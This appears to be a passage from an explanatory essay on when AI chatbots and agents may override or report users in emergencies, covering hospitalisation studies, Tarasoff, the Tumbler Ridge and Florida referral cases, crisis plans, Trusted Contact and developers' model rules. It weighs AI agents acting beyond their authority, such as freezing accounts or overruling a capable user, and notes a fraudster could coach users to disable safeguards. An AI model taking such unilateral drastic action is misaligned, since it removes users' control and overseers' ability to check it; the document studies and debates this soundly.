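Suppose strict doctors hospitalise 90% of their patients and lenient doctors 70%. Later, 1.9% of the strict doctors' patients and 1.7% of the lenient doctors' patients die by suicide or overdose. The extra deaths, 0.2% of patients, must come from the 20% whom only the strict doctors would hospitalise. Hospitalisation therefore raised those patients' risk of death by suicide or overdose by 0.002 / 0.20, or one percentage point.

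The real data covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. About 43% of the patients were people whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. For them, hospitalisation raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%, and the chance of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to about 5.9%.

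The researchers also looked for reasons and found that patients' earnings fell after they were in hospital, and that more of those who had never used a homeless shelter began to use one. Hospitalisation did not noticeably increase outpatient care or the use of prescribed medicines. A patient could therefore lose a job or a home because of a week in hospital without getting much lasting treatment.

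In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer criticised the approach, which works only if patients are assigned to doctors by chance. The data support that assumption, since patients' characteristics helped to predict whether they were hospitalised but not whether they saw a strict or a lenient doctor. The method also assumes that the emergency doctor affects later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. Nobody can test this directly, but it is more plausible because a different team treats patients on the ward.

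The larger limit is that the finding comes from one county with a high rate of hospitalisation and does not cover patients whom every doctor would hold, who are presumably the most ill. The researchers, replying to a reader of Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), agreed that effects almost certainly vary from place to place and said they had too few cases to tell which patients do worst. The county's human services department, Allegheny County DHS (2025), did not dispute the findings and accepted that the current system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend".

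Other evidence suggests that hospitalization helps some people. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of records from the US veterans' health service. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, those who were hospitalized were less likely to make another attempt in the following year. The analysis found no such difference among patients who had only suicidal thoughts or who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier.

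If the user in Case 2 meant to die, they belong to the group that seemed to benefit. They also need treatment for the overdose, which may save their life within hours, but neither study examined that treatment. Many users flagged by a company's detector will have written about suicide without attempting it, and the evidence for them is much less encouraging. The formula for deciding when to act on a flag assumed that acting on a correct one does some good. If an alert is likely to send the user to a psychiatric ward, where keeping them would be a judgment call, it may do more harm than good, even if the detector is more accurate.

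### Danger to other people

Unlike a user who refuses an ambulance, a user who plans to shoot a neighbour is putting someone else's life at risk, and the user's consent cannot make that acceptable. Most of the argument about capacity no longer applies, because a person who plans a killing with a clear mind is at least as dangerous as a confused one. The user still has an interest in keeping a conversation private, but the neighbour's interest in staying alive can outweigh it.

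The best-known case on this question began with a failed attempt to detain a patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him for psychiatric evaluation. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, this "duty to protect" could require warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

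A dissenting judge, William Clark, predicted that the duty would backfire because patients who expected their therapist to report them would stay away or hide their violent thoughts, and therapists would lose the chance to treat them. California later limited the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify.

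Lior, a legal scholar, proposed in April 2026 that AI companies could owe a narrow duty modelled on Tarasoff, which courts would apply case by case. Cheon, Joo and colleagues discuss the proposal in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026). The proposal is attractive mainly because the company may be the only one who knows about the threat, as Poddar's psychologist nearly was. But the psychologist had met Poddar, could question him and was trained to judge what he heard. A company has text from a great many strangers, and most of its alarms will be false when real danger is rare. If victims' families can sue over a missed threat and wrongly reported users seldom can, the company will report whenever it is in doubt. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that similar pressure leads doctors to hospitalise too many people. Requiring an actual threat against an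 identifiable victim, as California does, would reduce the problem.

For now, American law mostly permits companies to report danger but does not require them to. The Stored Communications Act restricts what email and messaging providers may reveal about their customers' messages. Its emergency exception lets a provider give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots. Christakis, whom they cite, objects that the exception was designed for email, and that AI companies now make these decisions privately and in large numbers without publishing how often they are wrong.

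### Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

A company makes a proactive referral when it reports a user's conversation to authorities who haven't requested it. Two events in 2026 became the standard examples, one of a company making too few referrals and the other of a company making a referral that troubled many people.

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been writing about gun violence. The company suspended the account but did not tell the police, and later explained that it had found no credible and imminent plan. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the victims were the user's mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13.

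British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, the lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports 30 more lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting, which the province's premier blamed on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

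It is hard for outsiders to judge how clear the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI has refused to give the province the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the police had visited in June 2025, they might have found weapons or a plan, or they might have had no grounds to act. Looking only at the user who went on to kill is also misleading, because nobody hears about the users who write similar things and never hurt anyone. But the case does show that suspending an account, which is a way of declining to help, leaves a dangerous person free to carry on elsewhere.

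The Florida case had the opposite outcome. On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she was about to attack the Lee County Sheriff's Office with a gun, and about 20 hours later that she had just bought a new one. According to Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (2026), an automated system flagged the messages, Anthropic's reviewers read them, and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home without incident and charged her with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she told officers that she used Claude like a diary. Hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a report linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law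 Enforcement* (2026).

Anthropic had a good reason to make that report, because the alleged messages named a target, a weapon and a time, and people at the sheriff's office could have died. The charge against her is harder to defend. Some laws on threats apply only if the threat reached, or could reach, another person. She had written to a machine, and the messages may have been a private outburst that only Anthropic's reviewers read before the police did.

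### Eight criteria for reporting a user

Cheon and colleagues developed eight criteria for when a referral is justified. They began from the principle that a company should use conversations only to answer the user and must justify any other use. This principle is their own moral judgment, and they did not survey users to see whether people share it. They then compared three sets of American rules on breaking a confidence to prevent harm: health privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Where all three agreed on a condition, the researchers usually made it strict.

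| Criterion | What it demands | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgment | Facts in the conversation support the decision, a human reviews it, and the company has published the factors that count | Required |
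| Appropriate recipient | Police hear only about danger to others | Recommended |
| Minimal information | The company hands over only what is needed | Required |
| Control over later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended |
| Notice | Users know the rules in advance, and hear of a referral once the danger is over | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

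A referral is unjustified if it fails a required criterion, and if it fails a presumptive one, it needs an exception the company has published in advance. Cheon and colleagues propose an exception for a user who has clearly begun to prepare an attack, for instance by getting a weapon or scouting a location, but has not named a victim or a date. A reviewer must first confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out.

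On the reported facts, the Florida referral meets the first three criteria and part of the fourth. The later use of the chat is a separate question, because the state charged the woman over the messages themselves. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge should have to approve such use separately. A company could then warn the police about an attack without also deciding, in effect, that the user will face prison for what she typed. If OpenAI described the chats accurately, Tumbler Ridge probably fails on imminence. Whether the exception would apply depends on whether the chats showed real preparations, which outsiders can't check.

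Three of the researchers then read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026, and judged how much each company had disclosed. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. OpenAI disclosed the most. Its safety notice limits police referrals to cases of imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and describes how trained staff review a case. But its privacy policy allows sharing data with governments for broader purposes, including the protection of rights and property, and no document states which of the two takes precedence. If the privacy policy does, OpenAI's limits are no narrower than the other companies'.

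None of the six companies requires an identifiable target, publishes the facts that decide a referral, or promises to tell users afterwards. But five have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data, so a user may hear about a police request but not about a report the company volunteered.

Anthropic's documents allow disclosure to prevent serious harm to any person or to property, and refer to the company's "sole discretion". Dellinger quotes a narrower passage about imminent physical harm or death, but Cheon and colleagues did not count it because it comes from a policy on answering government requests. The documents do not mention human review before a referral, although reviewers reportedly read the Florida messages. Companies may therefore behave better or worse than their documents promise, and the study could not establish which.

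OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, it told the Canadian government that it could now refer a user who had not explicitly stated a target, means or time. This might catch the next attacker, but the company has to guess more when users have said less, so the police will also question more novelists and people venting about a boss.

### When only the user is in danger

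Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. For months she had been confiding in a ChatGPT therapist persona named Harry. Her parents learned of this only months after her death, when the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but that it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

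Her death is the strongest case for alerting someone. ChatGPT had information that the people who could have helped her lacked. A human therapist who read those pages could have asked her directly, brought in her parents or, if necessary, started to have her detained. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

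The same facts support the opposite conclusion. Rottenberg chose not to tell her therapist, and she might well have told ChatGPT nothing either if she had expected it to pass on what she wrote, though nobody can know. Cheon and colleagues cite research that people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear coercion. They also cite warnings that automated detection of suicide risk can lead to confrontations with the police and needless time in hospital. Their evidence that reporting would silence chatbot users is indirect and comes from responses to government surveillance, such as a fall in views of sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013.

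Some users are also candid now because they misunderstand the law. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants wrongly believed that health privacy law protects these conversations as it does those with a licensed therapist. Publicising a reporting policy would correct that belief and probably make some users more guarded. That is a real drawback, but a company can hardly justify keeping its policy secret because users confide more when they are misinformed.

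For these reasons Cheon and colleagues recommend referring cases where the user is in danger to crisis or emergency medical services rather than the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, while the documents of the other five companies leave the possibility open. The recommendation is sound, but an ambulance service may still send the police along. Alerting someone the user chose in advance avoids much of the difficulty because the user has agreed to it.

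Legislators have so far required milder measures. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. California's operators must also publish their protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they have made. In both laws a "referral" means giving the user a number to call, and neither requires the company to contact a relative, an ambulance or the police. ChatGPT had done roughly as much for Sophie Rottenberg before either law took effect.

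The argument for an alert is stronger in Case 2 than it was during most of those months. The overdose may kill the user tonight, doctors can treat it, and if it was a suicide attempt, the law gives someone at the scene the authority to act. An alert would damage the user's trust as much as in any other case. If the overdose was an accident and the user is capable, no one at the scene has that authority, and an alert would bring a crew to someone who is entitled to send it away.

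### A formal model that leaves the choice open

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) works through almost the same dilemma in logic. GRACE is designed to keep an AI agent within moral limits by splitting it into three parts. A moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module picks the most useful of these, and a guard blocks anything outside the limits. The paper's running example is an AI therapist, meant as an illustration and not a recommendation.

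The moral module reasons from rules that can give way to stronger ones. The example uses three:

1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it.
3. If harm is foreseeable, report it.

The system starts with only the first two rules. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The module concludes that it must keep the patient's location private, so the AI does nothing. A human adviser objects that the AI should have reported the danger, and the system adds the third rule and ranks it above the first. The second rule also outranks the first, but the system does not rank the second and third against each other.

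The patient then sends the same message and adds a plea not to intervene. Now the second rule supports staying out and the third supports reporting. The AI can't do both, and the ranking doesn't determine which rule is stronger, so the moral module returns both options as permissible. The decision-making module then has to choose, and may consider how likely the patient is to go through with it, whether an intervention would work, and how each option serves its own goal of effective therapy. If it decides to report, the guard checks the details, such as whether the number it is about to call belongs to an emergency service.

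Leaving the conflict open is realistic, since detention law and the right to refuse conflict in the same way. But Jahn and colleagues separated the modules so that people could inspect and contest moral decisions, and leaving the conflict open gives the gravest decision to the part that is hardest to inspect. A developer could use the law to settle some cases. Reporting should outrank the user's wish when someone else is in danger, but not when a capable user has had an accident and refuses help. The law is divided on suicidal users who seem capable, so a developer would have to choose a ranking for that case and publish it. The second rule would also need rewriting, because any expressed wish currently triggers it, even if the patient is unable to decide.

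## Consent given in advance

People can settle some conflicts between safety and refusal by deciding, while they are well, what others should do in a crisis. Georgette Malette used a card to refuse blood, but people can use similar documents to authorise help. An authorisation is better evidence than hypothetical consent because the person actually gave it. It is harder to decide what to do if the same person later objects.

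### Advance directives and crisis plans

An advance directive is an instruction about future medical care, for when its author can't decide or communicate. Many people write one about the end of life. A psychiatric advance directive covers a mental health crisis. Such crises usually pass and may return, so the author often knows from experience what they are planning for. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025) lists typical contents, including the signs of a crisis, the person's preferred hospital and medicines, and whom to notify. When a patient writes the document with their treatment team, clinicians usually call it a joint crisis plan.

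The legal force of advance directives varies. In some places, a psychiatrist does not have to try the medicine requested in a directive. In England, a capable adult can make a binding refusal of future treatment, but doctors who treat a detained patient under mental health law can override it.

### Whether crisis plans reduce compulsory admission

The most encouraging trial comes from France. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, followed 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been hospitalised against their will within the past year. The researchers offered half of them help writing a directive, given by a peer worker, a trained supporter who has experienced mental illness. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of this group were admitted compulsorily,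 compared with 39.9% of the control group. The share admitted to hospital at all hardly differed (35.7% and 39.9%), so the offer may have worked partly by making people more willing to go in voluntarily.

The documents themselves probably did not cause the whole effect. Of the 196 people in the first group, 107 completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and clinicians complied with it in 22 cases. Yet about 25 fewer people had a compulsory admission than expected from the control group's rate. Talking to a peer worker about the early signs of a relapse may have helped even when nobody later consulted the document. Psychiatrists also knew which group their patients were in, which could have influenced their decisions.

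A larger English trial found almost no difference in compulsory detention. In *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 569 people to a joint crisis plan or ordinary care. Hospitals detained 18% of those with a plan and 20% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some sites did not carry out the plans fully, and staff combined them with routine meetings that made little use of patients' preferences. A meta-analysis that Tinland and colleagues cite pooled this trial with four others and found a 25% reduction in the risk of compulsory admission.

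The newest English trial was too small to settle whether crisis planning reduces repeat detention. Johnson and Lobban (2025), in *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention*, report on 80 detained patients, some of whom received help with a plan and a year of follow-up contacts. According to The Mental Elf's *Can crisis planning reduce repeat sectioning?*, 26 of 35 people offered this help avoided another detention, compared with 23 of 34 in ordinary care.

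Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, argue that the trials' disappointing results may reflect poor delivery. They cite research in which staff consulted directives in only about 20% of crises, and when they did, care matched the instructions 67% of the time. They compare the trials to a drug trial in which nobody checks whether patients receive the drug. That is a fair criticism, but patients gain nothing from a plan that an ordinary health service can't deliver. England's Mental Health Act 2025 gives health authorities duties to support people in making these documents, which may help. Software has the advantage that it can retrieve a user's stored instruction every time.

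Roa Contreras and colleagues conclude that directives lower rates of involuntary hospitalisation. The French trial and the pooled result support this conclusion, but the English trials suggest that the effect depends a good deal on who helps the patient write the directive and whether anyone reads it.

### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Similarly, a person who writes a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke that consent in the circumstances for which they wrote the directive.

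Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder has twice emptied her bank account during manic episodes, when she felt wonderful and refused all treatment. While she is well, she writes that if she stops sleeping and starts giving money away, doctors should admit her even if she says no. She wants treatment to start earlier than it did the last two times.

The Netherlands has regulated self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people complete one and that compulsory care is rarely based on one. In the United States, the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023), a model law for states to adopt, allows what a Hawaii Senate bill calls a "Ulysses clause".

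In Washington State, for example, a person writing a directive decides in advance whether they will be able to revoke it while incapacitated. If the teacher gives up that power and later refuses admission, a hospital may admit her only after a physician or nurse practitioner finds that she is incapacitated, obtains consent from the agent she named, and records that she needs inpatient care (*Wash. Rev. Code § 71.32.140*). A directive cannot authorise more than 14 days in hospital in any 21 (Revised Code of Washington, 2018). If she regains capacity and refuses to stay, the hospital must release her during reasonable daylight hours unless detention law applies (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 71.32.140*).

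### Whether the earlier or the present self decides

The case for following the teacher's earlier instruction is that she was capable and informed when she gave it. She knew how mania had harmed her, and she had time to think. She also predicted that she would refuse. If her refusal cancels the directive, she has no way to protect herself from a danger she understands better than anyone.

But the woman who is refusing now is the one who will have to stay on the ward. Her circumstances may have changed since she wrote the directive. She may have a baby at home, or her last stay in hospital may have frightened her more than the mania did. Her values may have changed too. People are normally free to change their minds without giving a reason, and a patient who has signed a consent form for surgery can still withdraw just before the operation.

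The common solution is to let people revoke their advance consent whenever they have capacity. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a directive that doctors could enforce only after finding that the patient lacks the capacity to decide about treatment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, however, notes that advocates of these contracts usually want them enforced even when the patient is probably competent. It opposes using the contracts for patients with this disorder.

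A Ulysses contract is useful even if it can bind only incapable people, whom doctors can often treat anyway. It gives doctors the patient's own instruction, so they don't have to guess her wishes. It can also help them assess her capacity. A doctor who has never met the teacher may see only a cheerful, articulate woman, but can learn from her directive that she sounds exactly like this two days before she gives her money away.

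This solution may still work too late. The teacher may pass a capacity test early in an episode, and the money may be gone by the time she fails one. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main obstacle to a workable model. The directives are meant to allow earlier treatment, but the earlier doctors act, the harder it is to be sure that capacity is impaired.

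### Trusted Contact in ChatGPT

OpenAI began offering a form of advance consent to adult ChatGPT users in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
2. The nominee receives an invitation that explains the role, and must accept it within a week.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious danger.
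4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
5. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no transcript or details of the chat.

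The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that no conversation goes to human review for this purpose unless the user is notified. Warning the user before anyone is told is fairer than a secret alert, but it also gives them time to remove the contact.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of ChatGPT's feature for people in crisis, but gave no figures (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either, and when she asked, ChatGPT's voice assistant at first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature does not yet work in voice conversations.

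OpenAI said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when a typed conversation shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. A user who agrees in that state is not planning calmly for a future crisis, so their agreement has less authority than an advance directive. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

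Some people at risk want this kind of help. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. They liked the idea of choosing someone while they were thinking clearly, but they had already joined a support group. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, warned that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to enrol, and that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others.

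Many people who could complete a psychiatric directive do not. Only 14 of the 198 people in the French control group completed one, although the researchers had explained the idea to all of them. Even in research projects, uptake is around 30–50% of those eligible, according to *Advance decision-making in mental health*. Uptake will probably be lower for a feature that users have to find in a settings menu.

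### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, a parent takes the place of the chosen contact. Once a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI can alert the parent to signs of suicide or self-harm and, since August 2026, eating disorders. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company also notifies parents about violations of its policies on violence. Parents can't use the parental controls to read the chats, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* explains.

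The parent's authority over a child justifies the alerts, so the teenager does not have to agree to each one. Teenagers also have less power to withdraw quietly, because the parent finds out if they unlink the account. However, Consumer Reports notes that they can open another account or use ChatGPT without logging in.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested the alerts in 2026. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. They explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived for two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks of sensitive conversations. Two came within the hour, one after three hours and one after three days.

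OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can begin, because it has to check that the adult is the right parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the company has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once that period ends. The delay would explain some of the missing alerts, but Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. The group suspects that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, in which case a teenager's first disclosure could go unnoticed.

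The low number of alerts per prompt is a weaker criticism, since one alert can cover many messages from the same child. The new accounts are better evidence because each should have produced at least one alert. When the organisation tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. OpenAI built Trusted Contact on the parental alerts, so adults may face the same problem, but these tests did not cover the adult feature.

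One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old whose mother had died, lived with an abusive father. An alert that worked as intended would have gone to the father. An adult who chooses their own contact can avoid that danger.

### When the user in Case 2 has named a contact

Suppose the user in Case 2 named their sister as their Trusted Contact last month. If tonight's overdose was an accident, the nomination does not cover it, because the user agreed only to alerts about suicide and self-harm.

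If it was a suicide attempt, there is a good argument for alerting the sister. The user chose her for a night like this, and may well have expected to be reluctant when the time came. The message would be short, and she could not detain the user.

But the user agreed to an arrangement that they could cancel at any time, and telling the AI not to contact the trusted contact is a natural way to cancel it. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether an objection in the chat counts, or whether removing the contact during a review stops the alert. If the user is capable of making the decision, either should be enough to stop it. If the company sent the alert anyway because the user had nominated the contact, it would be treating the nomination as a Ulysses contract, which holds people to an earlier choice despite their later objections, and the user never agreed to that.

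Under Washington state law, a capable person who refuses something in their directive waives that part without revoking it. Similarly, a user's refusal tonight could stop tonight's alert to the sister while keeping her as the contact for future alerts.

If the user lacks capacity, the refusal does not cancel the nomination, so the AI still knows whom they wanted to involve. When capacity is in doubt, the AI can remind the user that they chose their sister and ask what has changed. "We've fallen out and she'd make it worse" is a reason for the change. "She'd be better off without me" is the kind of belief Lockman described, which calls for more questions but does not prove incapacity.

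A company could also ask users at sign-up whether to send the alert even if they object at the time. A user who ticked that box would have signed a very mild Ulysses contract. It would bind them even if they were still capable of deciding for themselves, but it is easier to defend than one that commits them to a hospital stay, because it only allows a single message. A controlling partner could pressure someone into ticking the box, so a user who says that the contact is dangerous should be able to stop the alert, even though some people in crisis will lie about this.

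None of these arrangements works quickly enough for an overdose, and OpenAI warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, so the AI should keep urging the user to get medical help.

### Preset limits on an agent

In Case 3, the user could have protected their savings in advance. Suppose they had told the agent to hold any payment over €2,000 to a new recipient for 24 hours, even if they later told it to hurry. The agent could then hold the transfer even after the user had read the fraud warning and confirmed the payment, because the user had asked for that delay and foresaw that they might be impatient.

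This binds a user who may be fully capable, which the common solution for psychiatric directives forbids. But this user loses only a day and can still pay through the bank's own app, whereas the teacher could lose two weeks of freedom. The less a preset rule restricts the later self, the more authority the earlier self can reasonably have. A spending limit is even easier to justify, because the agent only has to decline payments above it.

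A limit that the user can lift instantly gives much less protection. In ChatGPT's Study Hours, for example, a parent or teenager sets a period in which new chats start in a tutoring mode. The software adds a short tag to the teenager's message, and the teenager can delete the tag. When Common Sense Media's testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. The tutoring worked for students who wanted it, so a removable limit is still useful as a reminder, but a fraudster on the phone would tell the user to remove it.

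An agent could apply stricter limits immediately and delay any loosening by the same 24 hours. This delay is hardest to justify when the user has a genuine deposit due at midnight and might lose out by waiting. When setting the limit, the user could name a friend who can approve an exception. Like a waiver in Washington, a single exception should leave the limit in force for later payments, but it should require the friend's approval because the user may be repeating what a fraudster tells them.

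The user also has to choose the limit. A 24-hour hold that a developer switches on by default and mentions in the terms of service has no more authority than any other clause the user never read.

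## Where the medical and rescue models fail for AI agents

A preset limit protects only the users who thought to set one. Everyone else depends on the rules that developers write for their agents, and on how well the agents follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their rules, and neither gives its models anything like an emergency doctor's authority. Consent law would justify some of that caution. The rest comes from differences between an agent and a doctor, several of which make emergency power riskier for an agent even where the law would let a human act.

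### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its agents to agree on a scope with the user before starting a complex task. In its example, an agent arranging a business trip to London proposes flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then asks whether it may start booking. Once the user agrees, the agent must stay within those terms, even if an action outside them looks good for the user. If it needs a wider scope, it must ask the user first.

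OpenAI's 2025 rules also bar its models from pursuing goals of their own, such as enforcing the law or morality. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI's staff may still report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police after reviewing a flagged conversation, but a human makes that decision.

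OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The new text encourages the model, now called GPT, to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, for instance that they might regret sending an angry email. But GPT must not treat its prediction of what someone may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Dworkin objected to hypothetical consent on much the same grounds. GPT also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so an agent barred from freezing an account may not persuade the bank's chatbot to freeze it.

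OpenAI may have weakened the user's protection by changing its guidance on controlling side effects from a "root" rule, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a default that the user can switch off. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Users who find an agent's caution tiresome will welcome it, but a fraudster on the phone could tell a user what to type to switch the rule off.

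Anthropic relies more on its models' judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own life. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may object but should then try to fix it the user's way. When a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever limits the business deploying it has set. This is the mildest of the five steps, so it does not override the user's wishes.

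The constitution is much more restrictive about drastic action on Claude's own initiative. Askell and colleagues accept that an AI could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, but they want Claude to rule this out for now because they don't think its judgment is good enough. This rule does not directly cover Case 2, because a user who refuses an ambulance has done nothing wrong. But it would be odd to distrust Claude's judgment about severe misconduct and still trust it to overrule a lucid adult about their own body.

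Askell and colleagues defend their general preference for judgment over rules by comparing Claude to experienced senior professionals whom people trust to work without a checklist. Emergency doctors are an obvious example. But hospitals trust doctors partly because doctors have things an agent lacks, including the chance to look at the patient.

### Judging a person from text

An ambulance crew that doubts a man's refusal can measure his blood sugar, look for a head wound and watch him try to stand. The agent has only what the user types and what the user's accounts contain. It can't smell alcohol or hear slurred speech in a text chat, and it may not know whether the person typing owns the account. The experts in the London capacity study also agreed less well with the interviewer when they had only transcripts.

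A defender of AI rescue could reply that emergency dispatchers never see their callers either. They send an ambulance based on a voice, and sometimes the caller is lying or mistaken. This is a good reply for Case 1. The dispatcher doesn't need to examine anyone because the crew will, and an AI that calls an ambulance for a silent user likewise leaves the examination to people who can do it.

The reply does not support an agent's decision to freeze a user's bank account, because nobody goes to the user's home to check whether the agent was right. The freeze is the whole intervention, and the agent bases it entirely on what it could infer from text.

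An agent sometimes knows more about a user than a doctor would about a patient. Vega had known Catherine Shine for less than two hours when he had her intubated, whereas an agent may have handled someone's email and payments for a year. It could notice that tonight's transfer is forty times larger than any the user has made before. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's new guidance explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from such context or let it override the details of a request.

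That limit is sensible because unusual behaviour is weak evidence of incapacity. Most people buy a house, leave a marriage or lend money to a brother only once or twice in their lives, and each would look alarming in a payment history. The history gives the agent a reason to ask about the transfer, but the user's answer should then count for more than the history.

### Money and data instead of life

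Doctors use the emergency exception when someone may die or suffer serious injury, while AI agents will mostly deal with threats to money, files and accounts. The legal doctrine of agency of necessity covers property, but only when the owner can't be reached in time.

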